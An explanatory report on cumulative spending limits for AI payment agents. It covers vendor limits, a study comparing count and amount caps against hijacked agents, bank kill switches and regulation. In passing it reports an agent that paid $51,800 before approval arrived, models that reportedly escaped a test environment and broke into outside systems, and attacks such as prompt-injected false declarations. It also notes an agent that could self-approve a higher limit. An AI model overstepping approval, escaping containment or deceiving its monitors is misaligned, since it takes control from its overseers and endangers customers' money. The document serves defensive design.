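*AESP* takes a child agent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget and also subtracts each of the child's payments from that budget. Taken literally, this would count the same money twice, so a programmer has to deduct each payment from the amount already set aside for the child. Under *AESP*, only the human owner can create a child agent, and the owner must sign its permissions, so a hijacked agent cannot create child agents with their own budgets.

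### When the cost is known only afterwards

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets a conservation law for delegation, under which the child agents' combined budgets may not exceed the parent's. Ye and Tan tested it on 50 research topics, each shared among three agents with a total budget of 100,000 tokens, and the allocations never broke the rule. However, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it.

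The software compares the limit only with the tokens already used, as freeCodeCamp's circuit breaker does, because the number of tokens in a call is known only afterwards. If L is the limit and m is the most that one action can use, the total can reach almost:

L + m

If the software checked after every action, as Ye and Tan describe, the last action must have used more than 16,000 tokens. They suggest keeping 10 to 15 percent of the total budget in reserve. That would be at most 15,000 tokens here, not quite enough to cover this overrun.

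A supplier payment has a stated amount, so the software can avoid this overshoot. The overshoot is hard to avoid when an agent buys a service that charges by use, such as data priced per query. The company then needs a maximum that the seller or the card issuer will enforce.

Ye and Tan also measured how much a budget reduces the useful work agents do. On 70 programming problems, agents with a budget and a maximum of three rounds used 90 percent fewer tokens than agents allowed six rounds with no token limit. They solved 52.9 percent of the problems, and the others solved 60.0 percent. The difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

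### Limits in Amazon's and Circle's products

Companies can also buy a payment service with spending limits built in. Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes limits in AgentCore, its service for running AI agents, and Circle, which issues the digital currencies USDC and EURC, includes them in its wallets for agents. The table compares the two, based on AWS's *Create a payment session* and Circle's guide to wallet policies.

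| | Amazon AgentCore | Circle agent wallet |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | One payment session | One wallet |
| Limits available | One maximum amount | Per payment, day, week and month |
| Period | From the start of the session until it expires | Rolling windows |
| If the customer sets no limit | The session may have none | 100 USDC a month |
| At the limit | Denies further payments | Rejects the request |
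| Stated delay in updating the total | None | None |

An AgentCore session lasts between 15 minutes and eight hours, according to AWS's technical reference, and *SessionLimits* lists a single setting, the maximum amount for that session. Each new session has a new budget, so a program that opened a $100 session every 15 minutes could spend $9,600 in a day. A company using AgentCore should therefore decide which software may create sessions and keep a daily total across them. One of Amazon's tools can create a session automatically with a default limit, which is convenient but makes the daily total more important.

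According to AWS, AgentCore reports the status "PROOF_GENERATED" once it has signed a payment. As in *AESP*, the company should count the money as spent from that point. CloudThat, a cloud training firm, says AgentCore reserves the amount before it pays. Amazon's guide to sessions doesn't describe that step, so a customer should test it before relying on it.

Each of Circle's four limits must be at least as large as the one for the next shorter period. Circle's command reference confirms that the time windows are rolling. A customer can set a limit for one blockchain as well as a global one, and the stricter value applies. The guide states that a global limit applies "on every supported" blockchain of a certain type, but it is unclear whether a $1,000 limit covers all of them together or each separately. If it covers each separately, an agent could spend several times that amount.

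With digital currencies, the owner of a wallet can approve another program to take money from it later, up to a stated amount. Circle counts the full amount against the limit when the agent submits the approval. If an agent approves 500 USDC for a currency exchange that then takes only 200, the count is still 500. But the policy does not cancel existing approvals, and a program can use those without passing through Circle's checks. A program with an old approval for 10,000 USDC could take far more than a new daily limit of 500, so the owner should cancel old approvals before relying on the limit.

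Circle requires a one-time code for any change to its limits and sends the code to the e-mail address linked to the agent's session. An agent that can read that mailbox could confirm a higher limit for itself, so the code should go to a mailbox that only a person can open.

Neither company states how quickly its totals update, but a customer can test this by setting a $10 limit and sending two $8 payments at the same moment. If both go through, the limit does not hold for simultaneous requests. If one is refused, the limit may hold, or the requests may not have overlapped, so the customer should repeat the test many times. Circle's policies do not work on test networks, so testing them requires real money.

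## Limiting the number of payments or their amount

The limits that Amazon and Circle offer apply to amounts. A limit on the number of payments can sometimes reduce losses more, even when the company has set its amount limit as tightly as it can. *ActWithin*, a November preprint by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), works out when this is true for one kind of payment batch. The payer has fixed the amount of every possible payment in the batch, so the two limits can be compared exactly. The EU lets banks choose between the same two kinds of limit for contactless cards, but a bank cannot know in advance what a cardholder will spend.

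### A batch with several approved versions

In the paper's example, an agent must make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. A recipient may have to change at short notice, for instance because a supplier has moved to another bank. The payer therefore approves one alternative recipient for each payment and allows at most one change in the batch. This gives five approved versions of the batch, one with no change and four with a single change.

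The payer later decides which version is current, but the payments are due before the bank can check that decision. An attacker takes over the agent, which holds valid permission for all eight payments (four originals and four replacements). The attacker cannot forge a signature or change an amount or a recipient, but can use the agent to mix payments from different versions, and each one will pass the bank's checks. Zheng and colleagues ask how much money can go to recipients who are wrong under the current version.

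The attacker cannot add an account of their own, because the payer has approved every recipient. To profit, they would need to control one of the approved accounts, such as an old supplier account that someone has broken into.

### Why the count limit saves 8 units

Zheng and colleagues compare adding a cumulative limit on the total amount of replacements with adding a velocity cap on their number, each applied over the life of the batch. With either limit, the agent can make at most four payments totalling 24 units.

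The amount cap must be at least 12, because a lower cap would block the approved version that changes the recipient of the largest payment. The count limit is one. Suppose the current version changes only the first payment.

| Payment | Correct recipient | Worst case with an amount cap of 12 | Worst case with a limit of one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Replacement | Original (wrong) | Original (wrong) |
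| 4 | Original | Replacement (wrong) | Replacement (wrong) |
| 4 | Original | Replacement (wrong) | Original (correct) |
| 4 | Original | Replacement (wrong) | Original (correct) |
| Total sent to the wrong recipients | | 24 | 16 |

Three replacements of 4 units total exactly 12, so the amount cap allows them all and the whole batch goes wrong. The count limit allows only one. Neither limit stops the agent from sending 12 units to the old recipient, because the limits apply only to replacements and that is an original payment.

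### Why no rule can do better

The payments in the last column are the same as those in another approved version, which changes only the second payment. If that version were current, the bank would have to make all four payments. The bank receives the same requests, with the same signatures and at the same times, whichever version is current. A rule that accepts these requests risks sending 16 units to the wrong recipients, and a rule that refuses them blocks an approved version of the batch.

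More elaborate software has the same problem. A program that recorded every payment and compared the whole sequence with the five approved versions would still have to accept these four. Refusing some batches at random would not work either, because every approved version must go through every time. Getting below 16 requires the payer to approve fewer versions or the bank to learn in time which one is current.

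### The general result

Suppose the payer allows up to q changes in a batch of n payments, and each replacement has the same amount as the original. Zheng and colleagues' result uses three sums:

H = the total of the q largest payments

K = the largest total, no greater than H, that any selection of the other payments can reach

S = the total of the q largest of the other payments (or of all of them, if there are fewer than q)

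The most that can go to the wrong recipients is then:

with the amount cap: H + K

with the count limit: H + S

The amount cap can't be lower than H, because the payer has approved a change to the q largest payments. In the worst case, those q payments are the ones that have changed, and the agent sends them to their old recipients, which accounts for H in both formulas. The agent then adds replacements for payments that should not have changed. The amount cap allows any set of replacements totalling at most H, while the count limit allows at most q replacements. The payments in S always fit within H, so K is at least as large as S and the count limit is never worse.

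The next table applies the formulas to several small batches.

| Payments | Changes allowed | H | K | S | Worst case with amount cap | Worst case with count limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 12, 10, 1, 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 24 | 22 |
| 12, 11, 11, 11 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 23 | 23 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 12, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 24 |

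The two limits work equally well when all the payments are the same size, because a cap worth q payments lets through exactly q of them. They also work equally well when the payer lets at least half of the payments change, because the whole batch can then go wrong under either limit. The count limit helps most when a few payments are large and many are small.

The paper's example is in fact the most favourable one possible for four payments and one change. When n is more than 2q, the count limit can reduce the worst case by at most this share:

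(n − 2q) / (2(n − q))

For four payments and one change, that is one third, the same as the fall from 24 to 16.

The count limit is still the best possible rule when replacements differ in amount from the originals, but the worst case takes longer to calculate and the comparison with H + K no longer applies.

A company could get the same protection from amount caps alone, but it would need many caps instead of a single counter. The example would need six, one for each pair of replacements, each equal to the larger payment in the pair. With 64 payments and 16 permitted changes, the same method would need more than a quadrillion.

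### How much difference it makes

To find out how large the benefit might be, Zheng and colleagues calculated both worst cases for many thousands of batches. They took 356,613 amounts from AMLSim, IBM's simulator of money laundering, and 1,980 from existing payment test scenarios. They grouped the amounts into batches in their recorded order, and invented the recipients and the permitted changes. Each percentage shows how much the count limit reduced the worst case, summed over all the batches in its row, compared with the tightest amount cap.

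| Payments in each batch | Changes allowed | AMLSim amounts | Test scenario amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8.20% | 2.88% |
| 16 | 4 | 16.23% | 10.12% |
| 32 | 8 | 16.71% | 12.18% |
| 64 | 16 | 16.88% | 12.52% |
| 64 | 1 | 1.32% | 0.58% |
| 64 | 32 | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main results, 16.23 to 16.88 percent and 10.12 to 12.52 percent, come from the three rows in which a quarter of the payments in a batch of 16 or more may change. The benefit almost disappears when only one of 64 payments may change. The amount cap can add no more than the largest payment, and in a batch that size the second-largest is probably almost as big.

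The number of changes allowed matters far more than the kind of limit. If q payments may change, the worst case under the count limit is the total of the 2q largest payments. In a batch of 64, 32 payments can go wrong if 16 may change, but only two can if one may change.

The researchers also kept the test scenarios' original payment sequences, recipients and balances, and allowed one change. The count limit then reduced the worst case by 2.69 percent. It helped in 286 of 760 sequences and made no difference in the other 474. This result is probably closer to what a company with one permitted change would see, although these scenarios are also artificial and the researchers again invented the replacements.

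Zheng and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They widened the range of batch sizes and limits after earlier tests showed small gains. They published results for the whole range, including ties, so readers need not take 16 percent as typical. But they have no data on how often companies approve alternative recipients in advance, or on how often attackers take over an agent that holds such approvals.

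### A test in a digital wallet

Existing software can enforce both limits. The researchers tested them in MetaMask's Delegation Framework, which lets the owner of a digital wallet give an agent limited rights to spend from it. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists a ready-made setting for each limit. "limitedCalls" restricts how many times the agent can use a permission, and "nativeTokenTransferAmount" restricts the total it can transfer. Other settings fixed the recipient and amount of each payment and stopped the agent from making both the original payment and its replacement.

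The test used eight payments totalling 125,233 units of test currency and allowed up to two changes. This gave 37 approved versions: one with no changes, eight with one and 28 with two. All 37 went through under both limits. The researchers then carried out the worst attack on each version.

| | Amount cap of 47,899 | Limit of two replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to old recipients (H) | 2 payments, 47,899 | 2 payments, 47,899 |
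| Replacements that should not have gone out (K or S) | 4 payments, 46,063 | 2 payments, 33,157 |
| Total sent to the wrong recipients | 93,962 | 81,056 |

The count limit reduced the worst case by 13.74 percent, but it still allowed almost two-thirds of the money to be paid incorrectly. The results match the formulas and confirm that the software keeps one counter for all the replacements. If each replacement had its own limit of one, the agent could have used all eight. The test used a single batch on a local machine and no real money, so it does not measure how well the limits would work in a busy payment system.

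### What the result assumes

The result holds only if a single trusted system checks and records every payment in the batch. If the four-payment batch could go through two banks with separate counters, each bank would accept one replacement, and the amount at risk would rise from 16 to 20 units. The count must also carry over when the payer signs the permissions again, or the agent would get another replacement each time. Zheng and colleagues have not tested their rule with AP2, whose restrictions on overlapping mandates may prevent the problem.

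The limit can also block the correct payment after an attack. If the hijacked agent uses the only permitted change on the second payment, the bank will refuse the replacement for the first. The correct recipient then waits for the 12 units until a person resolves the problem.

The 16 units are the gross loss, before the payer recovers anything. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in the fraud cases it handled, or 58 percent, according to Security Point Break (2026). This shows how far gross and net losses can differ, though the 58 percent rate doesn't apply to this example, where the payer knows and has approved every recipient.

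Three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with FluxA, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells payment risk controls and agent wallets that work within a single approved budget. But the proofs do not depend on FluxA's products, and the paper acknowledges that an ordinary count limit, set up correctly, protects just as well as its own system.

### When an amount limit is still needed

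A limit on the number of payments works well in *ActWithin* because the agent cannot change any amount. If an agent can change amounts, a single payment may cause all the harm. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of tests in a simulated bank, includes a task in which an agent must get a manager's approval before it transfers money from a reserve. In one attempt, an agent based on Google's Gemini had approval for $43,650 and then found evidence that supported $51,800. It asked for a new approval but sent the $51,800 while the request was still pending. A cap at the approved $43,650 would have stopped this transfer, but a limit of one payment would not.

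An amount limit is also necessary when the agent cannot know a transaction's cost in advance. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) simulated an attacker who offered an agent slightly unfair prices for digital currencies. The agent made 20 to 30 exchanges, each with a loss small enough to pass the check on single transactions. Only a $5,000 budget for the session's total losses limited the damage, which reached at most $4,760. A cap of 30 exchanges would have stopped none of them. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, so the test provides little evidence of how common such attacks are, but it shows why the budget has to track the total amount lost rather than the number of exchanges.

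Both designs in *ActWithin* keep the 24-unit cap on the whole batch, so the paper is not an argument for dropping amount limits either. A company can likewise limit the number of exceptions whose amounts it has fixed in advance and keep a cumulative limit on everything the agent pays.

### What waiting for confirmation achieves

In Zheng and colleagues' model, no money goes to the wrong recipients under whichever limit applies if the bank can confirm the current version before it pays. Often only some payments can wait for that confirmation, and the worst case under the count limit is then the total of the 2q largest payments that cannot wait.

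In the example, suppose the 12-unit payment can wait and the three 4-unit payments cannot. If the company holds back the 12-unit payment, the amount at risk under the limit on the number of payments falls from 16 units to 8. The amount cap also leaves 8 units at risk because the urgent payments are all equal, so the choice of limit no longer matters. If only the 12-unit payment is urgent, 12 units remain at risk.

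For the eight-payment batch in the wallet test, the researchers calculated the worst case for every possible set of urgent payments. The two limits tied whenever four or fewer payments were urgent. With five or more, the count limit was better in 88 of the 93 sets.

The wait for approval may be short. In *Bank-World*, the manager approved the $51,800 about three minutes after the agent sent it. In another attempt at the same task, the agent waited for the approval and got full marks. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured how long a program that controls agents' access to computing services kept accepting permissions after they were withdrawn. The delay averaged 2.6 seconds and never exceeded 5.2, because the program checked for changes every five seconds.

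Paper cheques take longer to stop. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, which made a duplicate payment of $544 because someone cashed the original cheque before the university stopped it. The university never recovered the money.

The company also has to wait for confirmation that the old permission has stopped working, not just that the bank has received the change. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) treats a permission as withdrawn only when every system that could accept it has confirmed that the permission is now blocked, and none has let a payment through during a set period afterwards.

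If the payer can sign several versions in succession, the bank needs evidence that the signed copy it receives is the latest, because a hijacked agent could present an earlier one. The bank must also refuse payments that arrive without this evidence, or the agent could leave it out.

Another design, from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), avoids having several valid versions at once. Each approval covers one execution of one version, and any change to the recipient or amount invalidates it, so the agent has no second set of permissions to mix with the first. But the payer or an automatic policy has to approve each change when it happens, and the change still has to reach the payment system before it pays.

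## What banks and supervisors ask of agents in 2026

Several large and mid-sized US banks are tightening controls on their AI agents after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A Reuters report in Hindustan Times describes the measures and gives the number of unnamed sources for each. At the time of the report, no bank had suffered a similar incident.

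| What the banks are doing | Sources |
|---|---|
| Separating agents from critical systems, and improving their ability to spot and stop harmful activity | 4 |
| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it created | 4 |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | 4 |
| Testing, reinforcing or extending the controls that keep passwords, activity records and security settings away from agents | 3 |
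| Restricting agents' credentials and the systems and activities open to them | 2 |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | 1 |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | 1 |
| Testing backup processes for use when an agent has to stop | 1 |

The same person may account for several rows, and even a count of four sources is not enough to show how many banks have adopted a measure. The two measures closest to a cumulative limit, which restrict working time and the amount of work, have only one source each. The report gives no figures for either, and it is unclear whether "work" means payments, money or computing.

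### Limits on time and on work

Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, described plans to deploy agents in 2026 that can work alone for hours, but said longer-running agents were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

A time limit is a weak control on payments because an agent can send so many in an hour. Suppose the invoice agent goes wrong at the start of an eight-hour day and sends a $9,500 payment every ten seconds for as long as it can.

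| Control | Payments sent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of work a day | 360 | $3,420,000 |
| One hour of work per run, with an automatic restart | 2,880 | $27,360,000 |
| 50 payments a day | 50 | $475,000 |
| $50,000 a day | 5 | $47,500 |

Knight Capital's software did its damage in 45 minutes, so a one-hour limit would not have interrupted it. A time limit is more useful against slow faults, such as a loop that runs unattended overnight. It also gives staff a regular chance to check what the agent has done before restarting it.

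Limits like these don't require anyone to predict the fault. Naresh Raheja, a risk consultant and former official at a US bank regulator, told Reuters that agents can behave in ways after deployment that testing did not reveal. A bank that has tested an agent against duplicate invoices and forged suppliers can still miss another kind of error, but the daily limit also caps the loss from that error.

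### Credentials and records

A limit on an agent works only if the bank can tell which payments are the agent's. Suppose an employee may pay up to $100,000 a day and an agent up to $50,000. If the agent gets the employee's password, it can pay $150,000 without exceeding either limit, and the records will show two-thirds of that sum as the employee's. Banks therefore have good reason to be interested in detecting agents that use human credentials.

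It is also a reason to keep activity records where the agent cannot change them. The sources described this mainly as a way to preserve evidence for investigators reconstructing an incident. One said that banks need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. But if a bank computes the agent's running total from the same records, an agent that can delete an entry can lower its total and keep paying past its limit.

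According to one source, the July incident showed that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. Any limit therefore belongs in a separate program.

### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, joined banks and technology companies in publishing *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper on a framework it helped to design. The framework puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Before acting, the agent must submit a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision.

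The envelope then passes through four components. The right-hand column gives what each would need to enforce a daily limit.

| Component | What it does | What a daily limit would need |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Matches the action to a registered agent before any other check | A link from each agent to its owner, so that the bank can add up several agents |
| Controls repository | Holds the rules, drawn from company policy, regulation, product terms and users' mandates | A rule that sets a ceiling on the sum |
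| Disposition engine | Applies the rules and decides what happens to the action | An up-to-date total that includes reservations |
| Audit log | Records every decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed | A later entry that shows whether the payment settled |

The disposition engine can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring, which the framework calls "observe". Denying works as a hard limit and observing as a soft one. With the invoice agent's $50,000 limit, an institution could execute the first four $9,500 payments, observe the fifth, escalate the sixth, and deny any that arrive while a person is considering the sixth.

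Whether the framework would do this depends on the rules the institution writes. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors the engine weighs: how reversible the action is, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is to regulators, and whether it is new or abnormal. If the engine assesses one payment at a time, the first four factors are the same for the fortieth payment of $9,500 as for the first. The fifth could reveal the problem, but only if the institution's definition of normal includes how many payments an agent usually makes in a day.

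Boksic also lists "exposure limits" among the framework's controls, alongside authorisation checks. An institution could read the term as a cumulative limit, like Nacha's limits on unsettled payments, or as a cap on the amount at risk in one transaction. Neither Boksic nor the legal summaries mention a component that keeps a running total, so the institution would have to supply one. Boksic works for Treblle, which sells software that records traffic between programs, and his article argues that SAFR needs such records. His description of the components nevertheless matches Rajah & Tann Asia's.

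### What the log records

For each decision, SAFR's log must record the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and the time each stage took. If the engine executed forty payments of $9,500, anyone could calculate the $380,000 total from the log's forty complete entries. But those entries help only investigators unless a rule checks them before the next payment.

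An institution that uses the log as its counter should include payments that the engine executed or observed and those that a person approved after an escalation, but not denied payments. The log records decisions rather than settlements, so a payment that the engine approves and the bank later rejects would stay in the total until something corrects it. Like any shared total, this one also needs a lock and a reservation.

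The counter should take amounts from the payment order itself because the envelope is an unreliable source for them. Boksic notes that the white paper itself warns that an attacker who has injected instructions into an agent could make it submit a false but internally consistent account of its actions. A hijacked agent might declare a payment of $950 and send an order for $9,500. The bank should refuse an order that differs from the one the engine approved.

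According to Fintech News Singapore, institutions can connect their agents to SAFR either by having the agent write an envelope before each action or by using a gateway that intercepts the requests an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway seems the safer place for a counter because it can also count payments that the agent has not declared, but only if every route to the bank passes through it.

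The white paper also criticises how institutions now refer decisions to people. Boksic quotes its description of the usual method as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. Knight's staff received 97 such e-mails before the market opened. A deadline and a better message would both help. If the agent's limit blocks 35 payments of $9,500, a reviewer who receives 35 separate requests may approve them one by one. A single request showing the $332,500 total would make the problem obvious.

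Rajah & Tann Asia reports that firms have already applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, where agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. The white paper's examples come from companies including Mastercard, Visa, Circle and Ant International. The published summaries do not report how much money the checkpoint saved in these trials or how many legitimate payments it delayed.

### Which expectations are binding

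No institution has to adopt SAFR. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what future guidance will contain. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS made no commitment when asked whether SAFR could become mandatory.

MAS's separate guidelines on AI risk carry more weight. MAS issued them on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. They cover every financial institution and every form of AI. Institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

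The guidelines make boards and senior managers responsible for AI risk and call for controls in proportion to it, including testing, human oversight, monitoring and cybersecurity. The Business Times does not list cumulative limits among these controls. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents, so more specific expectations may follow.

The US Federal Reserve's main guidance on model risk, SR 26-2 (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI in footnote 3, according to Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*. Model risk is the risk of losses from faulty or misused models, such as those that score borrowers. A bank's own risk management should still determine the controls for systems the guidance does not cover, according to a passage quoted in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. SR 26-2 therefore sets no cumulative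 limit for agents, but a US bank cannot treat the exclusion as permission to do without one.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed in a June 2026 draft that people approve high-risk actions by agents, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). Such a threshold would not stop an agent from making forty payments just below it. In its final guidance, published on 15 October, the FSB asks firms more generally to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A firm could use a running total as one of those triggers.

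The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. But one of Reuters' sources said US banks treat agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits.

Comparing an agent to an employee makes sense for credentials, since each should have its own, but it is misleading for limits. A clerk who needs ten minutes to prepare a payment can make about 48 in an eight-hour day, so a $10,000 limit on each payment also holds the clerk's daily total to about $480,000. The same limit does almost nothing to cap the daily total of an agent that can prepare a payment every few seconds. A bank that gives an agent a clerk's permissions therefore has to add a daily limit.

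| Text | Status | Does it limit totals? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule | Binding on brokers with direct access to exchanges | Yes, for orders, whatever software produces them |
| Nacha's rule on exposure limits | Binding on banks that send ACH payments | Yes, for payments not yet settled |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Supervisory expectations from October 2027 | Not among the controls that The Business Times lists |
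| SR 26-2 | Guidance for banks | Not for agents, which it excludes |
| FSB guidance | Not binding | Asks for triggers for human approval, which could include totals |
| SAFR | Voluntary | Lists exposure limits, which each institution has to define |

The two binding rules in the table predate AI agents and apply whatever produces the transactions. A US bank's agent that sends ACH payments for a business customer must therefore stay within that customer's exposure limit. But that limit covers only one customer's unsettled payments. An agent that works for 200 customers could send a wrong payment for each of them without exceeding any customer's limit, and only a per-agent counter would add those payments up.

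### Agents that use a customer's login

Banks have much less control over agents that their customers choose. In October 2026 several large US banks confirmed or extended restrictions on these agents. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* report that the restrictions vary from bank to bank.

| Bank | What it does about outside agents |
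|---|---|
| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or make transactions, but allows limited read-only access through certain approved data services |
| JPMorgan Chase | Keeps them out of its systems until its own protective tools are ready |
| Bank of America | Limits their access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for their payments |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them from its platforms |
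| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, and describes the number as not high |

IBTimes UK reported that some customers had given agents their usernames and passwords. A bank may then be unable to tell the agent from the account holder, in which case it cannot count the agent's payments separately. If a customer can transfer up to $5,000 a day but wants the agent to spend no more than $200 of it, such a bank could not enforce the $200 limit.

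| | Agent uses the customer's login | Agent has its own credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a faulty agent can send in a day | $5,000 | $200 |
| Effect on the customer's own payments | The agent can use up the whole limit before the rent goes out | At least $4,800 remains available |
| Who made the payment, according to the bank's records | The customer | The agent |
| How the bank stops the agent | It locks the login, which also shuts out the customer | It withdraws the agent's credentials |

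A second agent with the same login would make matters worse, because the bank would see payments from the customer and both agents as coming from the customer alone. The customer can tell each agent to spend no more than $200, but neither the bank nor the other agent has any record of that instruction.

Read-only access sets the agent's payment limit at zero, which avoids the problem but rules out useful payments. It also does not stop an agent from requesting a payment by telephone. IBTimes UK reported that some agents had contacted bank call centres, so a bank that blocks an agent online has to recognise it on the telephone too. Otherwise staff could make the payment for it, and the bank's records would again show a request from the customer.

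Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account, which would give the customer a chance to stop a wrong payment. But a customer who approves 20 payments of $200 in a day may not realise that they add up to $4,000, so the approval screen should also show the day's total.

There is little evidence of harm from agents. The October reports do not show widespread unauthorised transfers or losses, and a source familiar with Morgan Stanley said the bank had not seen rogue agents enter its systems. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from a checking account, which pays 0.1 percent on average in the US, to an account that pays between 3.3 and 5 percent. According to an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, reported by The Paypers, it would cost JPMorgan,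 Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings, to pay 3 percent on their non-interest-bearing deposits.

The security concern is valid even though the banks also have a commercial motive, because a bank cannot set a separate limit for an agent that shares its customer's login. But that problem calls for giving agents their own credentials rather than blocking them permanently, which would also protect the banks' cheap deposits. The Paypers reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, although officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an agent and who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

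### What a kill switch has to do in a bank

A bank that wants to stop one of its own agents can withdraw the credentials it issued itself. Besides switching off the agent's program, the bank has to deal with any other programs the agent has started and any payments already on their way.

The bank should first set the payment software to reject every new request from the agent. Staff then have time to deal with any other problems without further losses. Knight Capital's technicians instead tried to repair their software while it was still sending orders.

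Next, the bank has to withdraw the agent's credentials and confirm that every system has stopped accepting them. Many systems issue temporary passes that stay valid for a set period, so an agent may keep its access after the bank has cancelled its password. If a pass lasts for another hour and the payment route is still open, an agent that pays $9,500 every ten seconds can send the $3.42 million shown in the earlier table. The bank can prevent this by making the payment software check for withdrawn credentials before each payment. It should also change any employee's password that the agent has used.

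The agent's child processes are harder to find. A faulty agent might have divided its work among five sub-agents, each with its own credentials, and scheduled another payment run for midnight. Stopping the first agent doesn't stop the sub-agents or cancel the scheduled run. Four of Reuters' sources said that banks want their kill switches to identify such processes. This is much easier if the software that starts each process records which agent requested it. The bank also has to block new processes before it stops the existing ones, or a surviving sub-agent could restart the first agent.

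Each payment already under way needs its own decision. Suppose the bank stops the invoice agent at 2 p.m., after the agent has requested five payments of $9,500.

| State of the payment | Number | What the bank does | Effect on the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to go out | 1 | Holds it until a person has checked the invoice | Stays reserved |
| Scheduled for Friday | 1 | Suspends the instruction | Stays reserved |
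| Sent, but no reply yet | 1 | Finds out whether it went through | Stays reserved |
| Settled | 2 | Compares them with the invoices and asks for any wrong payment back | Counts as spent |

The kill switch can prevent at most two of these payments, worth $19,000. The other $28,500 has already left or may have left. A cumulative limit is still necessary even if the switch works perfectly, because it caps what the agent can send before anyone uses the switch.

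Bank staff need their own way to look up the status of these payments. Otherwise, withdrawing the agent's credentials would leave the bank unable to find out what had happened. A separate read-only account gives investigators that access, and the records remain available if they are kept where the agent cannot delete them.

### Keeping essential work running

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. One of Reuters' sources said banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial crime reviews. A late loan decision is inconvenient, but if an agent that screens payments for fraud stops, the bank has to either hold those payments or let them through unscreened.

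People can rarely take over all of an agent's work at once. Suppose an agent reviews 2,000 suspicious transactions a day, and a person needs five minutes for each. One employee can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so the bank would need 21 people to replace the agent. With five people, it could review 480, starting with the largest, and would have to decide in advance whether the other 1,520 should wait.

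A second agent is faster, but it may share the fault that stopped the first. If both are built on the same model, for example, they could misread the same invoice. In its June draft, the FSB warned that reliance on a few model providers could lead institutions' systems to behave in similar ways, according to The Asian Banker. Older software with fixed rules may be a better substitute, even if it refers more cases to people. The MAS guidelines give banks another reason to have a substitute, because under them an institution should consider suspending or replacing an outside AI service whose risks it cannot reduce to an acceptable level.

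Whoever takes over also needs the agent's running total and its list of pending payments. If the invoice agent had used $47,500 of its $50,000 limit, its replacement should start with the remaining $2,500. It should also use the same idempotency key for each invoice, or it may repeat any payment for which the first agent never received a reply.

Banks could make false alarms less disruptive by letting staff withdraw an agent's powers in stages. An invoice agent that can no longer pay can still read invoices and prepare payments for a person to send. Staff may act sooner if they do not have to shut down the whole operation. They would still need a way to shut off a hijacked agent completely, since it could misuse any access it kept.

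A bank can test the whole procedure with a harmless agent that starts two sub-agents, sends a payment to a test account and schedules another for the next day. After using the kill switch, staff should check that all three agents have stopped, that the scheduled payment does not go out and that the running total still includes the payment already sent. Citigroup's disabled duplicate check produced no alerts for months, and an untested kill switch could also fail unnoticed.

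## Choosing limits for an agent that pays invoices

The invoice agent in the earlier examples makes 12 payments totalling $20,000 on an ordinary day. It has an approval threshold of $10,000 and a daily limit of $50,000. The company has to decide whether $50,000 is the right figure and which other limits to add. The numbers in this section are illustrative, and another company should start from its own payment records.

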